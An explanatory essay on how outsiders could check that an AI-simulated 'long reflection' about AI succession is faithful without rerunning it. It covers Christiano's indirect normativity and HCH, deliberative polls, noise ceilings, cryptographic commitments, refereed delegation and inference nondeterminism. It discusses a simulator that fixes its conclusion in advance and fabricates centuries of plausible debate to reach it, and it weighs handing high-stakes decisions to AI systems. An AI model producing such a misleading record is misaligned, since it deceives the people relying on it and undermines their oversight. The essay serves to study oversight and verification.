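# Checking the faithfulness of an AI-simulated long reflection without rerunning it

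## What a simulated long reflection is and why its result cannot be confirmed by repetition

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values before taking steps it could not undo. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who promoted the idea, imagined real people debating for a very long time. In a simulated long reflection, an AI system, the simulator, would play the participants and produce centuries of their debates and conclusions within months. The simulation is faithful if the published record came from the announced program, if its participants conclude what real people would conclude under the same conditions, and if the final conclusion results from the recorded debate. This is hard to check because outsiders could not hold the same centuries of debate with real people and compare the conclusions.

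### From a million years to a few months

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *What is existential security*, puts the long reflection second in a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential, for instance by settling other star systems. MacAskill argues for waiting because of past moral errors. In an interview collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pointed to Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but still defended slavery. People today probably hold some equally bad belief without noticing, and a civilisation that expanded now would take that belief with it.

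The proposed length has never been exact. MacAskill spoke of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview of a million years. He thought even that was modest given that humanity may last for billions of years, and compared it to a person spending at least a few minutes choosing a career. He wanted as little as possible fixed in advance, including the method of moral reasoning, and he allowed that the debate might end in a compromise between value systems rather than agreement. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he treats the long reflection as one of several proposals for a society on track to a very good future.

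AI succession, the transfer of humanity's leading role to AI systems, is the sort of question a long reflection might settle, because people who had given up control might be unable to take it back. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing over most high-stakes decisions because AI systems could be more virtuous than people, better at hard problems and fast enough for a period of rapid change. He adds that there should be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and that they should remain willing to revise their values and first prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions. Critics worry that a handover would disenfranchise people, or that the AI systems would pursue goals no human recognises.

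One part of that essay depends directly on what a long reflection would find. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI systems decide like a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Somebody would have to find out those proportions. The illustrative split is 50% for totalism (which adds up everyone's welfare), 30% for person-affecting views (which hold, roughly, that an outcome matters through its effects on particular people) and 20% for critical-level theories (which count a new life as a gain only above some level of welfare).

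Expectations about AI have shortened the timetable for a long reflection. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities with technological change soon after. On that view, the irreversible choices come early and a 10,000-year pause looks unlikely. But fast AI could also speed up the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody will freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflect, but suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in those 1,000. Cutting those years to months only takes more speed. A simulator that covers three centuries in six months runs 600 times as fast as real time.

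Simulating people who reflect is different from assisting them, though. MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people kept the judgement of right and wrong, or gave it up very gradually. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, he said that telling a clever AI system to figure out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". In a simulated reflection, the AI system does all the thinking, and people have reason to accept the result only because it is supposed to be what they would have decided. If it isn't, the arrangement is very close to the one MacAskill warned against.

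### Deliberations that a machine works out

The idea that a machine might work out how a deliberation would end, without anyone holding it, is older than today's language models. It belongs to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called indirect normativity. As Pablo explains in *Indirect normativity*, this means specifying an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down. *Indirect decision theory* gives a formula for this. The AI system should choose the action *a* that maximises the expected value E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)], where *U*(*w*) is how good a person would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

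The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this into a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The definition starts with a mathematical description of one particular human brain and hypothetically gives that person a computer without limits. The person could use it to make a pleasant place to work, create a community of colleagues, and think for as long as the problem required. The process outputs a number, and the AI system's goal is to make that number high. Nobody ever runs the process, so the AI system has to estimate its output, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to carry out. Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

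Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's LessWrong post announcing the idea, doubted that an AI system could make the estimate at all. Christiano had argued that if people can see that the imagined deliberator would condemn torture, an AI system that reasons as well as people can see it too. One reader replied with a variation in which the definition contains not the brain data but a cryptographic hash of it, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. People would still expect the deliberator to condemn torture, but the AI system could not reach that conclusion from the definition alone. The answer in the thread was that the system could use the models people have of one another, or ask people. The reader objected that using such a model already takes some understanding of people. The answer looks better now than it did in 2012, because language models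 learn a workable model of people from human writing, without a brain scan.

Other objections in the same thread remain more relevant. A person shut in a box to answer one moral question might grow resentful and answer wrongly out of spite. Small early choices about the imagined surroundings might change everything that came later. Christiano himself added that someone who learned they were living in a hypothetical might change their mind about how much people in hypotheticals matter. In each case, the imagined deliberator could reach a conclusion that real people would not, even if the estimate were perfect.

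Christiano's later construction, HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", more closely resembles a simulated reflection. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with a question-answering machine that replies exactly as that person would. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. Someone considering whether AI succession is acceptable can therefore pass narrower questions to copies, who pass still narrower ones to further copies, and each copy returns its answer to whoever asked. Christiano considered HCH the best precisely specified model of a human's enlightened judgement, but also "a pretty problematic model".

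Perfect imitation is out of reach, so Christiano also defined versions that somebody could build. In one of them, HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm *P* replaces the imitation, and the output is *P*'s prediction of humans consulting HCHᴾ. This system cannot be more capable than *P*. Christiano was unsure whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgement. He thought that a more guarded person would make the system more likely to reflect their interests but less capable. The same doubt applies to a simulated long reflection, because its participants are also predictions responding to the conclusions of other predictions. Its advantage over the deliberation of 2012 is that somebody actually runs it, which leaves a record for outsiders to examine.

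### Why running it again does not help

Scientists who doubt an experiment can repeat it, but repeating a simulated long reflection with real people would take as long as the reflection took inside the simulation. The decision about succession would be due centuries before they finished. They would also be a different group from the simulated one, and real groups with the same starting point may well reach different conclusions.

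Rerunning the same simulator is easy, but it can only expose errors that vary from run to run. Suppose that 45% of real people would accept AI succession after the full debate, but a slant in the simulator's training makes its participants 10 percentage points too willing. Suppose also that chance moves the result of each run by about 5 points. Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the effect of chance to about half a point but does not reduce the slant. The runs cluster around 55%, so the operators report a stable majority for something that most real people would reject. The close agreement between runs would, if anything, make people more likely to believe the wrong result.

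This is an extreme case of a wider problem in AI safety, which is how people can supervise AI work that they could not check directly. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight. Some divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Others set AI systems against each other, as in debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

### The parts of faithfulness

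"Is the simulation faithful?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

The narrowest question, run integrity, is whether the published record came from the program and inputs that the operators announced. A run lacks integrity if, for example, the operators dislike an early verdict, rewrite what the participants knew, and publish the new record without disclosing the change. Even good evidence of run integrity would not show that the simulation portrays people accurately, because a program can run exactly as announced and still portray them badly.

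The simulation's fidelity is how close the simulated participants' conclusions are to those that real people would reach under the same conditions. For example, simulated devout participants might drop a religious objection to succession after four polite exchanges, when their real counterparts would have held on to it for generations. The record would then be wrong about people even though no one had tampered with anything.

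The recorded debate may not have produced the conclusion. A simulator might decide at the start to approve succession and then write three centuries of lifelike argument that lead there, and panels of real people might still agree with most of the individual exchanges. The transcript alone is not enough to tell whether the conclusion would have changed if the participants had found a decisive objection in the second century. Part of the answer may lie in information the simulator has but does not report. Researchers study how to extract such information as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

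Showing that a simulation is faithful does not show that its conclusion is morally right. A faithful week-long simulation of Aristotle's contemporaries would very likely have endorsed slavery, and an unfaithful one might have condemned it by accident. How much faithfulness matters depends partly on one's view of ethics. For someone who thinks that what is good for people just is what they would endorse after ideal reflection, the result of a faithful simulation under ideal conditions comes close to being the answer. For someone who believes in independent moral facts, the result is evidence, which is how MacAskill treated it. He hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct view if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him doubt that one exists.

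Someone who believes in moral facts might prefer to skip the simulated people and ask a superhuman moral reasoner directly, which is roughly what Bentham's Bulldog recommends. But people have no agreed way to judge whether its answers are correct. Claims about what people would conclude are at least claims about people, and some of them can be tested.

### An invented case

Suppose a simulated reflection covering three centuries concludes that AI succession is acceptable under stated conditions, for example that the AI systems have passed long trials and can still change their values. The record is a tree with the conclusion at the top, supported by three subclaims. These might be that such systems would decide better than people, that a handover would not wrong the people who lose control, and that humanity can verify the conditions beforehand. Each subclaim rests on three more, and so on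 for ten levels. The tenth level holds 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sub-debates, with 29,524 claims above them, including the conclusion.

Every sub-debate at the bottom has a brief, a transcript and a verdict. The brief states what the participants know, believe and have already settled when they begin. For example, twelve people in the 140th simulated year might learn from their brief that AI systems have run several cities well for decades, then debate whether a generation may bind its descendants to AI rule. The transcript records their argument, and the verdict, say nine to three in favour, feeds into the claim above.

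A human panel could take that brief and argue the matter again in a day. At that rate, a single panel working every day would need about 162 years to get through the whole bottom level. Many panels could share the work, but each would start from a brief that the simulator wrote, so it would accept without checking whatever the simulated people had settled before.

Whether one bad verdict can reverse the conclusion depends on how the claims combine. If every claim needs all three of its subclaims, each of the 59,049 sub-debates is pivotal, meaning that reversing its verdict would reverse the conclusion. If two out of three are enough, a tree in which every verdict is favourable has no pivotal sub-debate. But under the same rule, 1,024 favourable verdicts in the right places, fewer than 2% of the total, can make the conclusion favourable even if all the others are unfavourable.

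Errors can also enter on the way up the tree. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step of reasoning may be mistaken, so a catastrophic mistake becomes more likely the more steps people take before checking their reasoning against the world. If each of the ten steps from the bottom of the tree to the top had an independent 95% chance of being sound, all ten would be sound only about 60% of the time.

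## What the simulation should match, and how much real deliberations vary

A simulation is faithful if it reaches the conclusions that real people would reach under the same conditions, so someone has to decide what those conditions are. Suppose that in one sub-debate, in the 140th simulated year, twelve people consider whether a generation may bind its descendants to AI rule, and they vote nine to three in favour. The operators might mean that real people like these would vote that way, or that they would do so after a better debate than real politics allows. The vote might also be one of several that the same brief could have produced.

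### Three possible targets

If the simulation should match what actual people would conclude, it has to include their impatience, their party loyalties and the propaganda of the day. Its output is then a forecast, which outsiders can test by giving the simulator the same brief as a real group that has yet to meet, then comparing the verdicts afterwards. But an accurate forecast may describe a terrible debate. If a domineering faction would have bullied everyone else into accepting AI succession, the simulation has to reproduce the bullying and the acceptance.

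Advocates of a long reflection want something better than that, so a more natural target is what people would conclude under specified better conditions, such as balanced evidence, plenty of time and no threats. Outsiders can test a claim about those conclusions only if they can create the conditions themselves. They can give a panel balanced evidence and eight hours of discussion, but not full information, so no human panel could contradict the operators' claims about what "fully informed" people would conclude.

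Both of these targets depend on there being one conclusion to match. The alternative is to match the spread of conclusions over many possible runs. If 60 of 100 real groups with the same brief would vote in favour, then about 60 of 100 simulated groups should too. Testers need several groups per brief, because a single vote against is weak evidence of a mismatch when 40 of the 100 real groups would vote against anyway. Using several groups also lets testers estimate how often a conclusion is reached. A conclusion that 60% of possible reflections reach is much weaker grounds for an irreversible step than one that 99% reach, even though the majority verdict is the same.

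Operators can ask the simulation for the spread of conclusions that real deliberations would reach under ordinary conditions or under better ones. For a decision about AI succession, the most useful target is probably the spread under better conditions that people can actually create, because that spread is worth knowing and real panels could show that the simulation's estimate is wrong.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

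Social scientists already have methods for creating better conditions on a small scale. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue, given the time and resources to consider it more deeply. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the steps. The organisers draw a random sample of citizens and ask each person's opinion of a set of proposals. They then hand out vetted, balanced reading material, put people into small groups for structured discussion, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they ask for everyone's opinions again. The result is the change between the two polls, and participants don't have to agree. In 2019, 523 Americans took part in a deliberative poll called *America in One Room*, whose subjects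 included tax and benefit reform.

A citizens' jury instead ends in a report or recommendation. The policy scholar Roger Pielke describes the method in *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?* Organisers select citizens at random and give them one specific policy question. The citizens meet over days or weeks, with access to expert testimony and relevant information. The leaders of the exercise then issue the report or recommendation to policymakers or the public.

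A simulated sub-debate with a verdict resembles a jury, while a claim about what share of humanity would accept succession resembles a poll. The difference matters because a simulator can get every individual's starting opinion right and still get the group's verdict wrong. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) compared the awards of more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, with the members' judgements before they talked. The awards were systematically higher than the median member's earlier judgement. They suggest that arguments for a higher award have a built-in rhetorical advantage over arguments for a lower one.

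A simulator of actual people has to reproduce that upward shift. Under the better-conditions target, the operators first have to decide whether the simulation should include it. If the advantage is purely rhetorical, they may want conditions that remove it, but it will still affect a panel of real people.

Polls have an advantage for testing because they record each participant's views before and after deliberation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual question, whether deliberation increases or decreases polarization, leaves out whether it reshuffles who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. Suppose four participants start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale of support for AI succession. If each moves up by one point, they end at 3, 5, 7 and 9. If they end at 9, 7, 5 and 3 instead, the final average and spread are the same as in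 the first case, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. A simulator that gets the average and spread right could still be completely wrong about who changed their mind, and in a long simulation that error would carry over because the same people go on to the next debate.

### Whether repeated deliberations agree

The most direct way to measure how much deliberations vary would be to give the same question to dozens of citizens' juries, each a new random sample from the same population. The closest experiments each study one source of variation.

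Part of the variation is chance in the conversation, such as who speaks first or which example people remember. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, isolated this by bringing the same online jury back together without its members realising. The members talked by text under pseudonyms, and the researchers changed how those pseudonyms appeared, so people who had already decided one case together appeared to each other as strangers when they took up a similar one. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that small early differences would grow into different judgements. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials. The result suggests that deliberation can be reproducible, but the study covers only the case in which the people stay the same.

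How a group's views shift during deliberation can depend on who is in the group. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens in like-minded groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals, from Boulder, became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives, from Colorado Springs, became more conservative, an effect called group polarization. Deliberative polls, which mix people with differing views, have had the opposite effect. In the polling data that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

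These studies differ in their issues and methods as well as in who was in the room, and 63 people is a small sample, so the contrast does not prove that mixing people makes the difference. But it suggests that who deliberates with whom may matter. If the simulated devout talk mainly to each other, their objection to AI succession may harden over a generation, whereas in mixed groups it may fade. A specification that doesn't say how the operator will group participants is therefore missing something that could decide the result.

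A long reflection also varies because later debates build on earlier ones. A process is path-dependent if early accidents affect where it ends up, which we can detect by running the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They gave 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, a list of 48 unknown songs to play, rate and download. Some participants chose independently. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

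The same songs did very differently in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers made popularity more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of downloads, the outcomes became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent, because knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. Even a simulator with a perfect model of every participant in such a process could give only the odds of each result.

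People might be harder to sway on politics than on their taste in songs. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, repeated the design with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans across two experiments. They wrote 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies, and pretested them to find ones on which people had few fixed opinions. In eight of each experiment's ten worlds, the colour of the text showed which party had so far been more likely to agree. In the other two, participants answered without that information.

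In the first experiment, the parties ended up much further apart in the eight worlds with influence, but which side each party took was close to arbitrary. Thirteen of the 20 statements appealed more to Democrats in one world and more to Republicans in another. The first ten people's positions predicted later participants' positions fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), while the parties' leanings without influence predicted them poorly (0.18). In the second experiment, participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree, and had to pick an explanation before giving their own view, which apparently drew their attention to the issue itself. The correlation with the first ten people's positions fell to 0.42, and leanings without influence became the better predictor.

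Path dependence therefore varies with how people deliberate. Participants in these experiments never exchanged arguments, and Macy and colleagues accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on familiar controversies. A debate in which people have to give reasons might turn out more like their second experiment, or like the steady juries of Hu and colleagues. But most people have no settled view on AI succession, and they might take their cue from whoever speaks first.

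For a reflection lasting centuries, it matters even more whether the effects of early accidents fade. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music data and found that the worlds with influence were converging towards the ones without it. Macy and colleagues found no convergence in their political experiment, although they could not rule it out over a longer run. They attribute the difference to what participants saw. In the music experiment, each download of an unpopular song raised its visible count and made the next download more likely, so mistakes could gradually correct themselves. In the political experiment, participants saw only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters did not change what others saw.

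The briefs in a simulated reflection can work either way. If participants in the 140th year learn from their brief only that their grandparents settled the question of AI-run cities, the brief resembles the colour of the text, and a seven-to-five vote from the 80th year becomes a fixed premise. If the brief also includes the vote and the losing arguments, the participants have some reason to reopen the question. Neither format is obviously more realistic, since real societies often forget close votes.

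### The noise ceiling

Real groups disagree with each other, so a simulator should not be expected to agree with them perfectly. Suppose researchers give each of 100 briefs to two human panels, and the two panels reach the same verdict on 80. If a simulator also agrees with a human panel on 80, it differs from people no more often than they differ from each other, so its 80% is not evidence of a fault. The noise ceiling is the best agreement a simulator could show with a human panel, given how much two human panels differ. For a simulator that varies as people do, the ceiling in this example is 80%.

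Let *p* be the share of possible human panels that would accept the claim in a brief. Two independent panels agree if both accept or both reject, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is the same for every brief, 80% agreement means that *p* is about 0.89 (or 0.11, if most panels would reject). A simulator that accepts the claim in a share *q* of its runs agrees with a human panel with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *q* equals *p*, this equals the probability that two human panels agree.

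| How the simulator behaves | Agreement with one panel if 89% of panels accept | Agreement with one panel if 60% of panels accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varies as human panels do | 80% | 52% |
| Always returns the majority verdict | 89% | 60% |
| Always returns the minority verdict | 11% | 40% |

In the middle row, a simulator that always returns the likelier verdict scores higher than both the supposed ceiling and a simulator that gets the odds exactly right. If testers reward raw agreement, developers will build simulators whose verdicts never vary.

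A score of 80% doesn't prove that the simulator is faithful either, even if human panels agree with each other 80% of the time. Suppose there are 100 briefs, and 89% of panels would accept the claim in each one. Two panels would then agree about 80% of the time. A simulator could return the majority verdict on 89 briefs and the minority verdict on the other 11 every time, and still score about 80%. Those 11 might be all the briefs about religion. Human agreement would also be 80% if every panel agreed on 60 briefs and panels split evenly on the other 40, but then no simulator could do better than 80% on average. To tell these situations apart, testers have to give the same brief to more than two panels.

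A simulator that always returns one answer is unfaithful wherever real groups would split, even if it always picks the more common answer. If 60% of real groups would accept succession and 40% would reject it, a simulator that accepts in all 100 of its runs makes a divided humanity look unanimous. It also hides the failure to converge that MacAskill would count as evidence against moral facts.

The distortion grows when debates build on one another. If 60% of real groups would choose the more common option at each of ten successive decisions, with each choice setting up the next, only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, would choose it all ten times. A simulator that always takes the more common option would produce that history every time. The other sequences might lead to the same final conclusion, but replaying a simulator that never produces them can't show whether they do.

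### Whether a prediction can stand in for the reflection

Even a simulator that gets the odds right might be predicting the wrong thing. Stefan Torges, in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, divides reflection into learning (coming to more accurate beliefs) and becoming (changing what one values and how one decides). AI systems can speed up learning enormously, but he argues that becoming is different because a change in values comes from living through the experiences that produce it. If an AI system told someone that with enough reflection they would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, they would not start wanting to do so, but would learn a fact about a possible future self and still have to decide what to do about it.

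Torges thinks a reflection can be finished in months only if people hand nearly all of it to AI systems. He expects them to have good reason to do that for learning. For becoming, it would mean giving control of the future to successors shaped by thousands of years of reflection that present people never went through. Those successors might want a world that present people neither understand nor care about.

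He adds that a prediction of one's own choice is no help in making it, because the prediction feeds into the choice. There are three possibilities:

- Exactly one prediction would stay true after the person heard it. Either they would have chosen that way regardless, or the prediction causes the choice.
- No prediction would stay true, for instance because the person defies whatever they hear.
- Several predictions would each come true once announced, so whoever picks one is making the choice for the person.

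The same thing can happen to a whole population. Suppose 45% of people would accept AI succession if they heard no prediction, but some follow the crowd, so that announcing a share *x* moves actual acceptance to 0.3 + 0.5*x*. If the operators announce 45%, acceptance rises to 52.5% and the prediction is wrong. If they announce 60%, acceptance is 60%, so the only accurate announcement turns a minority into a majority. A single defiant person can make every prediction false, but if a large population's response varies continuously with the announced figure, at least one figure, and possibly several, would come true. This is because a continuous curve from the range 0–100% to itself must somewhere meet the line on which the announced and actual shares are equal.

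Torges also relies on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that no procedure for idealising a person is privileged. Carlsmith is arguing against the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value. Even giving people more information is not a neutral way to idealise them, because facts alone do not settle how to trade one value against another, and people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Using the procedure that people already favour fails if they are torn between several, and leaves no room for their favourite to be a mistake. Using the one that their idealised selves would favour is circular, since even brainwashing would qualify if it left people grateful for it.

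This is a practical problem for anyone who chooses better conditions as the target, because reasonable procedures can have different effects. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with a language model about either policy proposals or an unrelated topic, using the same 65 proposals as four earlier deliberative polls. Among those who discussed the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. But the gap between the parties, which had narrowed in the polls, did not narrow after the conversations with a model. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, an operator choosing between them for three centuries of simulated debate would not be making a neutral choice.

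Defenders of simulation can grant most of this and reply that a counterfactual about a specified procedure can still be true or false. An example is "If 100 panels of twelve randomly chosen adults discussed this brief for a day, without having heard the simulator's verdict, about 60 would accept the claim." This can be true even if the procedure is not privileged. The prediction also can't change the panels' choices if they haven't heard it, so testers would have to convene them before the operators publish the verdict, or use sub-debates whose verdicts are still secret.

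The reply works for a brief that real panels can discuss in a day. It is weaker for the whole reflection, because a specification of three centuries cannot fix every birth, war and bestselling book. With those details left open, there may be no single conclusion that people would reach, only a distribution of conclusions that depends on how likely the operators assume each event to be. The operators can at least run the simulation under several defensible procedures and see which conclusions appear under all of them, since those conclusions do not depend on which procedure is best. Carlsmith allows that different procedures may agree on a good deal, for example in ruling out some options.

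The reply also leaves open whether anyone should follow the result. A true statement about what people would conclude after 300 years gives people today a reason, perhaps a strong one, to think again, but on Torges's view they still have to decide whether to follow it.

His distinction is also a problem for the human panels. A real panel can read in a minute that AI systems have run several cities well for decades, but its members have not grown up in those cities, trusted those systems with their children or watched their parents' objections die out. If the panel votes against AI rule and the simulated participants vote for it, the simulator may have simulated a change of mind that would never have happened, or the panel may lack the experience that would have caused it. More panels with the same brief would not show which explanation is right, because their members would lack that experience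 too.

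## Confirming that the recorded simulation was run as described

Outsiders can check run integrity, meaning whether the published record came from the announced program, even though they may never find out how real people would vote after growing up in AI-run cities. Run integrity is the only part of faithfulness with mathematical guarantees. These are possible because, although a population could reach many different conclusions from the same brief, a program has one correct output for each input, provided the input includes any random numbers it uses.

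Besides rewriting a brief after an unwelcome verdict, dishonest operators could switch to a cheaper model for the less interesting simulated centuries, or run the reflection fifty times in private and publish the run they like best.

### Fixing the record before anyone inspects it

The basic tool against tampering is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. If the operator publishes the record's fingerprint on Monday and the record on Friday, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the record changed in between.

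A refinement called a Merkle tree lets people check one piece of a large record without downloading the rest. In the invented case, the operator hashes each of the 59,049 bottom-level sub-debates to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, is left. To show that a particular sub-debate was in the record, the operator reveals it with the 16 fingerprints needed to recompute the path up to the root, which add about half a kilobyte of data.

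The operator has to publish the root before anyone chooses what to inspect, and must not be able to predict or influence the choice. Using public randomness to make the choice prevents both. For example, everyone could agree in advance to pick the sample using a lottery draw held the day after publication.

Drawing the sample by lottery is more complicated than calculating it from the root, but it gives the operator only one chance to pass with a falsified record. Suppose the operator has falsified 1% of the sub-debates and inspectors rerun 300 at random. The sample misses every falsified one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the sample were calculated from the root, the operator could keep making trivial changes to the record, such as adding a comma, and recalculating the sample until it missed every falsified sub-debate. This would take about 20 attempts on average.

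If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random samples catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, points out that the size of the record hardly affects this probability, which is why sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If each claim needs only two of its three subclaims, turning a wholly unfavourable tree favourable takes at least 1,024 false verdicts, and 300 samples would catch at least one with 99.5% probability. But if every claim needs all three, one false verdict could change the result, and 300 samples would find it only about 0.5% of the time.

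Committing to the finished record doesn't stop the operator from choosing among the fifty private runs. Even if only one run in ten would endorse AI succession, at least one of the fifty almost certainly would, and its record would have come from the announced program. To prevent this, the operator can commit to the program, the starting briefs and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) before the official run. A public draw then supplies the random numbers, so the operator has only one official run to publish.

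### Two operators and a referee

A commitment prevents undetected changes to the record, but the record could have been false from the start. Redoing the entire computation would show whether it was, but would take as much computing as the original run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* that a referee with very little computing power can get the right answer from two or more operators, as long as at least one of them is honest.

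Two operators run the same program on the same inputs. After each sub-debate, each operator fingerprints the state of the run, meaning the record so far plus anything else the program needs to continue. If their final fingerprints match, the referee accepts the result. If not, the referee proceeds as follows:

1. The referee asks both operators for their fingerprint from halfway through the run. If the two match, the operators parted in the second half. Otherwise they parted in the first half.
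2. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the split, then on half of that, until one sub-debate is left. Because 2¹⁶ = 65,536 is more than 59,049, this takes at most 16 comparisons.
3. The operators now agree on the state just before that sub-debate and disagree on the state just after it. The referee obtains the earlier state, checks it against the agreed fingerprint, and reruns only that sub-debate.
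4. The referee rejects any operator whose next fingerprint differs from the result.

An honest operator cannot lose this procedure. All its fingerprints are correct, so the state both operators agree on is correct, and the rerun reproduces the honest operator's next fingerprint. A dishonest operator can give the referee inconsistent answers, but this only changes which false step the referee finds.

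The number of comparisons grows very slowly with the number of steps. If the 29,524 claims above the bottom level also count as steps, the referee needs just one more comparison. Canetti and his co-authors built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace the idea to refereed games in complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions two rivals with unlimited computing power. If one of them is honest, the verifier can settle any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve in exponential time. Debate between AI systems is a related method, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) adapts refereed games to judging learned models.

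Language models complicate the last step, because rerunning even one sub-debate takes an enormous number of calculations. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, therefore continue the search inside the model. They designed their protocol mainly for training but say it extends directly to inference (running a trained model). The referee finds the first step where the operators' results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With fewer than 100 saved states to compare, Verde's operators send all the fingerprints at once, which is quicker than repeated halving.

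The guarantee fails if no operator is honest. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining operator's false result. If they agree on a false result, the referee has no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues add that operators may suffer related faults, for instance because they use the same data centre.

For a decision about AI succession, two hostile governments might make the best pair of operators. An honest operator only has to run the program correctly, and each government would have a reason to expose the other if it didn't. But both would need a copy of the simulator, and if somebody had tampered with the software before they received it, the two governments would agree on the wrong result.

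### When honest operators disagree

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest operators get identical results, but with language models they often don't. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set it to always choose the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word), which should have removed all chance, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

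This happens because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two words are almost equally likely, which one the model writes can depend on how many other people are using the server.

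Differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change a word in the simulation. That change can alter the next speaker's reply, then a verdict, then every brief that mentions the verdict. Two operators who both ran the simulation honestly would get different transcripts from early in the first simulated century, and a referee whose hardware rounds in a third way might reject both. The changed word doesn't make the simulated reflection less accurate about people, since neither version is a mistake.

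Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem on one type of hardware by rewriting the calculations so that their order no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model released in 2026, report that their own version causes very little slowdown.

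Getting matching results on different types of chip is harder. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, add numbers in the same order. It roughly doubled the time needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model, and it works only when the whole model fits on one GPU.

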